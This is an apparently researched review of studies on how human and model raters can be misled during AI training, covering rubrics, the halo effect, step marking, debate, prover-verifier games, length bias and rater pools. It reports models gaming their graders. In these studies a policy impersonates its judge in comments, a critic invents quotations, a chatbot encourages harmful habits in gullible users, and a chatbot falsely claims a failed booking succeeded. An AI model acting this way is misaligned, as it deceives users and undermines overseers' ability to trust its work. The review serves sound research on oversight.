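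The experts also noticed what the training had neglected, judging the trained model's plans more feasible only 36% of the time and clearer to carry out only 44% of the time. During training, Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, had given the plans lower and lower marks for efficiency while the training grader's marks rose. The researchers had limited plans to 750 words and chose the version of the model from step 100, shortly before the two graders' overall scores began to diverge, so the experts did not see what longer training would have produced.

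People may share at least one of the model judges' weaknesses. When these experts marked criteria individually, they tended to accept any criterion the plan addressed, even imperfectly. A policy trained on such marks could learn to mention each requirement without meeting it.

People also can't mark enough answers to replace the judge directly. A training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt for 300 steps, or 153,600 answers. With ten criteria per answer and 20 seconds per criterion, marking them would take about 8,500 hours. So developers would still need a reward model, with its prediction gap.

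The test with edited answers would be much cheaper to repeat with people. A developer could delete the key advice from a few hundred answers, add irrelevant detail to others, and see how raters' marks change before training anything. This kind of check matters more for the most capable models because, as Goel and colleagues point out, no stronger model exists to detect when a policy has begun to fool its grader.

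## Experiments that ask raters separate questions

Asking people about specific points makes their ratings more useful for training, but confident answers can still mislead them. In experiments from 2021 to 2023, models trained on ratings of single rules, sentences or steps were often better than models trained on overall verdicts. But crowdworkers looking specifically for factual errors still missed most of them, especially in assertive answers. These experiments used models much weaker than today's, and none measured how often people approve wrong outputs under each kind of question.

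### One rule at a time

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot with a list of rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. Study participants talked to the chatbot and tried to trick it into breaking the rules. Raters judged separately whether it had broken each rule, and DeepMind used their judgments to train a reward model to predict violations. It trained another reward model on people's choices between several answers to the same question, then used both models to train Sparrow.

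Participants who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The original chatbot broke rules roughly three times as often.

Training on rules evidently worked, but this doesn't show that separate questions work better than a general one, such as whether an answer was harmful. Sparrow's rules were also fairly easy to apply, since a rater can usually recognize a threat without looking anything up. DeepMind considered factual correctness hard even for experts to verify, so it asked raters whether an answer was plausible and whether the evidence Sparrow had found online supported it. Raters answered yes to both for 78% of factual questions, but a plausible answer supported by evidence can still be false.

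### Marking errors by sentence and type

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared specific and overall judgments more directly. A model answered questions in a short paragraph, using passages the researchers supplied. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages, and information missing from the answer as a whole. In a separate task, the same workers compared pairs of answers overall. Each task took about six minutes per question, but the comparisons covered four answers and the marking only one.

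Workers agreed with each other more about each type of error than about which answer was better. The reward models also learned more from the specific marks. One identified the more complete of two answers 71% of the time, while the model trained on overall preferences identified the preferred answer only 57% of the time. Specific questions therefore seem to narrow the prediction gap.

The policy trained on specific marks made fewer factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences. In 200 comparisons, workers found the first policy's answer more complete 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. They preferred its answer overall in 61 cases (30.5%) and the other policy's in 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied. This difference in overall preference could easily be due to chance.

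The same workers provided the training data and evaluated the results, so any error they habitually missed would have gone unnoticed at both stages. But unlike the rater in the bridge example, they had the passages to check against.

In the experiment, removing the reward for one aspect of quality also made the policy worse in that aspect. Without the reward for relevance, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers became about three quarters longer. Without the reward for factual accuracy, it answered more directly but made up many more facts. Policies trained on rubric scores from models also got worse in ways the criteria didn't cover.

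In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark the parts of a response they liked and disliked and explain why. The model rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and the researchers trained on the pairs of versions from before and after each rewrite. This worked better than training on ordinary comparisons. But it relies on what people like, so raters could still mark a convincing falsehood as a part they liked.

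### Looking for errors and missing them

Specific questions help less when the answers take effort to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check outputs for ten types of error and another give overall scores from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. Training on overall scores therefore does little to reward factual accuracy, which is a good argument for asking about facts separately.

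To test whether people answered the separate questions accurately, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in these outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows how often each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
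|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

In cautious outputs, crowdworkers reported factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive outputs, they did so less than a tenth as often. Complex language had no such effect. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per row, so their percentages are rough, but the gap for assertive outputs is too large to be due to chance.

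Misrepresentations of the request are especially informative because people could have found them just by rereading it. Yet when the wording was assertive, crowdworkers reported only about one for every seven that the researchers found. Giving people the evidence doesn't help much if they think they don't need to look at it because the tone is confident.

Working conditions probably explain part of this. Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned twice as much per pair of outputs for checking errors as for overall scoring. But judging from the hourly pay, they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. With seven types of error to look for in each output, that leaves about 12 seconds per judgment, including reading time.

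The researchers also seem to have combined several people's marks by majority vote, as they did in their first experiment. A majority vote discards an error that only one person in four noticed.

Training may make the problem worse, because raters tended to give higher overall scores to outputs that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Optimizing for their approval could therefore favor an assertive style, which hides errors even from people who are looking for them. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which was more assertive than other models at the same level of perceived quality.

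### The halo effect

People may miss errors when answering specific questions because of the halo effect, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as a rater's overall impression influencing ratings of specific qualities.

Hosking and colleagues found evidence of it by occasionally showing raters an output that answered a different request. Raters correctly marked these outputs as less relevant. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on what the user asked and the instructions had told raters to judge each point separately. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse. Those problems are easier to see, so people may rely on their general impression mainly when a question is hard to answer.

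A halo effect can undo much of the benefit of a rubric. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and raters check two of them but score the other three from their general impression. A policy that makes a good impression can then earn 60% of the reward without meeting any criterion.

The halo effect is hard to measure because good qualities often go together. Someone who organizes an essay well may also write good sentences, so similar scores for both don't prove the rater was careless. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, therefore defines halo as the correlation between a rater's separate scores beyond what the writers' true abilities explain. It uses scores from trained human raters as a baseline for model judges.

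*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) offers less direct evidence. Raters compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had polished. They tended to find the polished versions clearer and more exciting. They also found them slightly more authentic, though the researchers hadn't asked the model to improve authenticity. This could be a halo effect, or the editing may have made the texts sound more authentic. The raters disagreed a good deal about authenticity, and those interviewed said that everything except clarity was hard to judge.

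A rater's impression can also come from outside the output. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Language models have a similar weakness when they act as raters. In the strategy research study, telling a language model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model changed its ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

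Vague criteria also produce inconsistent answers. For *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), two experts rated 30 reviews of scientific papers. Their agreement was 0.46 for overall quality but averaged only 0.18 across 12 separate aspects, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In response, the researchers wrote new guidelines with six aspects. Wu, Hu and colleagues probably found the opposite pattern because their questions were more concrete. Raters can agree more easily on whether a passage supports a sentence than on most aspects of a review's quality.

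Agreement isn't enough, though. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed fairly well about which outputs contained factual errors, even though they missed most of them.

### Marking each step of a solution

Researchers can test specific judgments more directly in mathematics, because they can still count the correct answers as they increase the optimization pressure. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions one step per line. People marked each step as good, bad or ambiguous, usually stopping at the first mistake. They gave about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.

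One reward model learned from these marks to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. A second reward model learned only from whether solutions reached the correct final answer.

Multiplying the step scores keeps good steps from making up for a bad one. If one step has a 10% chance of being correct, the whole solution can't score above 10%. Rubrics that add up marks lack this protection. But multiplying also gives long solutions lower scores: 20 steps, each 98% likely to be correct, give a score of 67%, while five such steps give 90%.

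Lightman and colleagues drew up to 1,860 solutions per problem and kept the one a reward model scored highest. With the reward model trained on steps, that solution was correct for 78.2% of problems. This model did better than the one trained on final answers at every number of solutions drawn, and its lead widened as the number grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

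These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison on a smaller scale. They replaced the human raters with the large reward model trained on steps. They trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using either the large model's labels for each step, its single label for the whole solution, or an automatic check of the final answer. Training on steps worked best for every amount of data tested.

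The experiments are good evidence that step-level marks make a reward model harder to exploit, but weaker evidence that they make people harder to mislead. This is because the main comparison was with an automatic answer check rather than a person's overall verdict. The automatic check accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong, but confident wording can't affect its result.

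The people marking steps also knew the correct final answer. In the phase that produced most of the data, about 87% of the solutions reached a wrong answer, so the people marking them usually knew there was a mistake to find. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had no such warning, and neither would someone rating a research report.

Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for people to mark by repeatedly looking for wrong ones that their current reward model rated highly. With the simulated rater, a similar strategy made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. Choosing outputs this way is useful for finding exploits, but it requires a way to tell which outputs are wrong.

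In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that marking steps and checking final answers led to similar error rates on grade-school math. Lightman and colleagues think their results differ from Uesato's because they used far more step-level marks. In both their large and small experiments, they tested the method only with best-of-n and did not train a policy against the reward model.

Since then, researchers have looked for cheaper ways to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human marks as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. Its method instead rewards a model for correctly predicting whether a solution reaches the right outcome, which encourages the model to check the steps as it reasons. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step-level checking to biology protocols.

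*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that reward models that score individual steps typically fail to generalize to harder problems. According to *VeriGate* (2026), policies trained directly against these reward models can exploit the models' systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned judgments by having a program check each step, but this works only where someone can write down exactly what a valid step looks like.

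### Judging a book by its parts

Splitting a task can also make it affordable to rate. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People compared summaries of one piece at a time and judged them only against the text the model had received. Judging summaries of whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point, because someone would have needed to read each book.

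To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries scored much lower than those written by people, and significantly lower than its own summaries of individual parts of a book.

Errors build up because raters at the higher levels assume the lower summaries are correct. Suppose each of four levels gets 5% of its facts wrong. Every rater sees a summary that is 95% faithful to its source, yet about 19% of the facts in the final summary are wrong. The method does let anyone who suspects an error trace it down through the summaries to the original text.

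Some errors don't show up in any single part. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only that passage might well have approved the summary. A novel may also build up love or resentment through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The final summary then misses a major theme even though every part looks fine.

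Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they are less likely to make this kind of mistake, but raters who see only one passage are no better at catching it. Adding some ratings from people who see everything, as Lang and colleagues suggest, would help. If the scores for the parts keep rising while the scores for the whole don't, the policy may be exploiting how the developer split the task.

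## Experiments that limit what raters are shown

People judge a model's answers more accurately when they can check its claims against a source that the model can't alter. In one large experiment, people answered questions about a story they hadn't read after two models had argued over the answer using automatically checked quotations. They got 88% right, compared with 60% without help. There is much less evidence that shorter answers or fixed formats make people harder to fool. Developers still have good reason to watch length, because training for approval tends to make answers longer whether or not they improve.

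### How much of the reward comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and preferences generated by a model (RLCD). To separate length from other improvements, they grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Model judges compared the trained policies' outputs with the base policy's.

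| Preferences | Average length in tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Wins against base policy, ordinary training | Wins against base policy, reward for length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

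For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

Training the policy on length worked about as well as training it on the reward models. The judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the base policy, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to make them longer. Length is therefore hard to correct for, because it is partly an exploit and partly a sign of a more informative answer.

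All their corrections during training had drawbacks. Subtracting a penalty for length kept the reward from rising at all on two of the three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary training only 45% of the time. Rescaling the rewards shortened WebGPT answers almost as much, and the judges liked them nearly as well as those from ordinary training, but on RLCD they preferred the rescaled version only 41% of the time.

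The researchers traced most of the problem to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what it had learned seems to have been that people chose longer answers.

Researchers can correct for length in evaluation by comparing only outputs of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did with their length bands, or by adjusting for it statistically, as some public leaderboards do. Either method can hide a real improvement if the better answer is longer because it explains more. Controlling length also leaves other exploits in place. In the medical experiments with rubrics, halving the length limit barely made the answers more appropriate.

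### Checked quotations and opposed advisers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise models that know more than their judges. Two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using hard questions from QuALITY cut down to two possible answers, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task. The debaters could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments.

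A program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, they tested a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time while the judge asked questions. In each of three rounds, each of the two debaters could write 150 words and a single adviser could write 300, so both kinds of transcript were limited to 900 words.

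| Help available to the judge | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed debaters | 88% | 76% |

Two debaters helped more than one adviser because the opponent presented evidence that a dishonest adviser would leave out. Brevity and checked quotations can't explain the difference, because the word limits were equal and the lone adviser had checked quotations too. People who went wrong with one adviser usually did so because they hadn't got the adviser to reveal the key quotations. In most of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had argued weakly and chosen poor quotations.

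People did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read a transcript. In the transcript-only debates, discarding judgments made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. A developer could likewise drop low-confidence ratings before training.

These judges were better prepared than most raters. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and selected 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. The final test produced 953 judgments but covered only 47 questions, all of which had a clear answer in a text that a program could search.

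### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they optimized the arguments for persuasiveness. They generated up to 32 drafts of an argument and had a model without access to the story pick the most persuasive one. They also had models criticize and revise the arguments.

With one adviser, a model judge became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. Selecting arguments that a model judge preferred improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, perhaps because the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending the truth. With two debaters, the judge became more accurate as both became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained a larger advantage. This held for several model judges, including ones whose preferences hadn't guided the selection.

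In the first result, the approval gap widens under pressure, and the second suggests that an opponent can reverse this. But people judged only one level of persuasiveness, so we can't tell from this experiment whether their accuracy would also have risen with persuasiveness. The pressure was also moderate. Picking the best of 16 drafts in each of three rounds makes a particular series of arguments at most 4,096 times as likely, and reinforcement learning can increase the likelihood much more.

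In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model to solve competition-style math problems, with a weaker, fixed model judging whether each answer was right. When the Gemini model trained without an opponent, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

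Adding a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when an automatic check of the answer determined the reward.

In early runs, however, the critic wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was criticizing, and the judge often believed them. A quotation checker like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment would catch these fake quotations.

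### Later debates with human judges

Debate experiments with people have had mixed results from the start. Kenton and colleagues recount that in 2022 experiments, arguments from human debaters, limited to one or two turns, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

With more recent models, debate has done better than a single adviser. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after advice from a single adviser. Debate helped skeptics less, although it made them less overconfident.

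In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about obscure scientific and technological developments in three turns of up to 100 words, with no shared text to quote from. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

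Guessing would give 50%, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Judging from the reported percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the adviser group about 80, so the 9-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined individual judgments in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

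An adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline. Real models are right more often than that on many tasks, and a user can ask them what they think. In two studies, *Confirmation bias* (2025) used this kind of open consultation as the baseline, and none of its more elaborate forms of assistance led to better judgments overall. The paper also says that no such method was known to have beaten open consultation in a published test with a modern frontier model and human judges. Debate may still be useful for training, because a policy under optimization may not stay as honest as the models people consult today.

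Debaters can also win through their style of argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. In most of them, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, fallacies, extra words or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. Both sides had instructions not to invent facts. Across 369 people, the tricks shifted verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra words had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but no trick had a statistically significant effect on its own.

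The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one model judge, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of typical rhetoric. They also never tested debates in which both sides used tricks, though both probably would after training. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order might explain the gap, but the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the gap could equally arise because the two stories where that side spoke second were harder.

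People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. They may simply have been more careful readers, so telling everyone to look at physical evidence might help less than this gap suggests.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors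 judging these solutions as judging the base policy's. So training can make errors harder to catch even when the reward doesn't depend on human approval.

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy alternates between two steps:

1. They train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that do.

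The sneaky solutions then become training data for the next verifier, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find a new one. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. A verifier ten times smaller made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round.

In a test of the result, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments of solutions under the same 45-second limit. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions with each round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the base policy's and were correct much more often. This is unusually direct evidence that making answers checkable for a weak model also helps people check them in a hurry.

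The method achieved about half the accuracy improvement that came from training on correct answers alone. It also needs known answers for training. In a pilot, people seemed to get worse at spotting the flaws in sneaky solutions as training went on. But the pilot had only 10 people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

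Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could explain it. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form while keeping the same answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A version of the original method scored only 22.3% with the same small models.

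This removes almost all of the loss in accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge the translations. That matters because about 43% of the translated answers were still wrong, and a tidy explanation might make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Explanations, answers and evidence

Studies of people using AI advice support this worry. A review of earlier work in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) concludes that people given long explanations tend to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (2026), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

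*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared forms of help more directly. Its raters checked factual claims using search results, and some also saw different parts of a model's analysis. The comparison covered only claims the model was fairly unsure about. When the model was right, showing raters just the evidence it had collected raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3%. When the model was wrong, the evidence didn't make them less accurate. The other forms of help made raters rely too much on the model, so their losses when it was wrong cancelled out their gains when it was right.

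For training, the difference between these two kinds of help matters more than their average effect. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10% more of a model's right answers and 10% more of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy may hardly change, but a policy that can't find the right answer now has a reliable way to earn approval for a wrong one. It wouldn't have this option with evidence that raises acceptance only of right answers.

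Incomplete evidence can mislead raters, however. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims less accurately when the search for evidence had missed relevant passages, and they were overconfident in their wrong judgments. If the policy chooses the evidence, it can learn to leave out whatever contradicts its claims.

Hiding the model's answer without offering anything better also has drawbacks. *PaperTrail* reports that removing direct answers made people less likely to accept wrong ones, but it often slowed them down and didn't reliably help them decide when to trust the model. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when people had first chosen wrongly and the model's correct suggestion came with a text explanation, those with no AI experience switched to it 76.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those with experience.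 Explanations may therefore help experienced raters less than novices.

### Fewer words, a fixed format or checkable claims

These three changes often come together, as in a short answer with numbered steps and citations, but they protect against different exploits.

A word limit stops a policy from winning raters over just by writing more. Kenton and colleagues' critic is the clearest example of this problem, and Khan and colleagues also found that a model judge favored longer arguments even when they were worse. The evidence from people is weaker, since the effect of extra words that Liu and colleagues estimated could be due to chance. A limit also doesn't stop short falsehoods, such as the invented newspaper line in the bridge example, which might take only twenty words. The main drawback is that a limit can leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake, as Kenton and colleagues saw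 with 150 words in their own experiment.

A fixed format has the least evidence behind it. Kenton and colleagues had the policy write its solution in numbered steps of limited length, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. They speculate that following the format left the policy less capacity for the mathematics. Lightman and colleagues' solutions also had one step per line, but people marked each step individually. A format seems useful when it lets someone check a part they would otherwise skip, and of little use if the rater still gives one overall verdict.

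Limiting raters to claims they can check is the best-supported restriction. Khan and colleagues tested it separately from debate, though only with a model judge. The judge became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not use the quotation system, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when the debaters could show only quotations, because any free text made it easier for the dishonest side to persuade the judge.

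Checking quotations requires someone to supply a trustworthy source and a way to search it. That is easy for a short story, harder for a question that draws on hundreds of scientific papers, and perhaps impossible for a judgment of taste. A genuine quotation can also mislead. If a newspaper reported in 1912 that a town's bridge would open the following year, a policy could quote the report accurately as evidence that the bridge opened in 1913, and the program would mark the quotation as verified. An opponent with access to the same archive could then quote the paper's report that the bridge actually opened in 1931.

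## What annotation studies show about mixing and rotating raters

Models can learn the habits of the specific people who produced their training data, and a policy that can tell which rater is judging it can exploit that person while treating everyone else well. Mixing raters and hiding their identities from the policy should make this much harder. It helps less with mistakes that most raters make, and exploits learned from one group of people have worked on another. No published experiment seems to have trained policies on human ratings to compare rotation, random assignment or different ways of pooling.

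### Whether models learn individual people

Crowdworkers wrote the questions in many older language benchmarks, and a few writers often produced most of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models learned these writers' habits along with the task. They gave a model the identity of each question's writer. Then they trained it on some writers' questions, tested it on questions from five small groups of other writers, and compared the results with a random split of the same size.

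| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without → with the writer's identity | Largest drop on new writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% → 56.4% | 23 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% → 55.3% | 10 points |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% → 84.5% | 5 points |

Telling the model who wrote each question improved its accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The model could also identify the most prolific CommonsenseQA writers from their text alone. To test whether new writers' questions were just harder, Geva and colleagues moved a small share of one person's questions into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that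 unfamiliarity with the writer had lowered the model's accuracy. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

Of the three datasets, MNLI had the most writers and the least bias, so a greater variety of writers may help reduce bias. But MNLI also had far more examples and a different task, and three datasets are too few to tell which of these differences explains the lower bias.

Raters reveal less about themselves than writers do, because they often only pick an answer. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters from the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so about seven eighths of the models' improvement over guessing carried over to new raters. But the new raters came from the same screened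 pool, so the result may not apply to different kinds of people.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) examined two more varied datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of raters, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from 5. If the model predicts a comparison well only after training on it, it has memorized that comparison.

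In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. They didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. A reward model trained without that wave would have predicted their choices poorly, so the makeup of a rater pool can matter more than its size.

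The reward models easily predicted people's choices in unseen comparisons when people had preferred the longer or more compliant answer. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models mostly had to memorize the choice. So with new raters, a reward model tends to rely on simple rules such as favoring length, and a policy can exploit those rules whoever the raters are. These findings are statistical associations, so they don't establish how the reward models reach their scores.

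### When a policy can recognize the rater

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or drinking. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which described the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

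Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Averages over a whole pool can therefore hide harm to a few people, so developers need to check how the policy treats each kind of rater.

The chatbot learned to target exploitable users even without notes that mentioned gullibility. In follow-up tests, half of the users were exploitable. In one test, the only clue was the user's favorite color, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned the harmful behavior even faster than before. In another, the chatbot had no notes and all users opened with the same messages, so it could identify exploitable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully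 in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes:

- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. They did improve benchmark scores, which could make the chatbot look safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful. This often reduced harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

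The filter also changed how the chatbot misled people. In a setting where a booking tool always failed, the chatbot had learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped doing this and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this new tactic, even though its input included the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive.

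The researchers chose which simulated users were exploitable and what those users rewarded, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond this way. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of exploitable users from a clue, even without instructions to do so.

Paid raters are usually harder to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only exploits that work on average across the pool. The exception is when raters talk to the model themselves, as they did for both PRISM and Community Alignment, because random assignment then hides little about them from the model.

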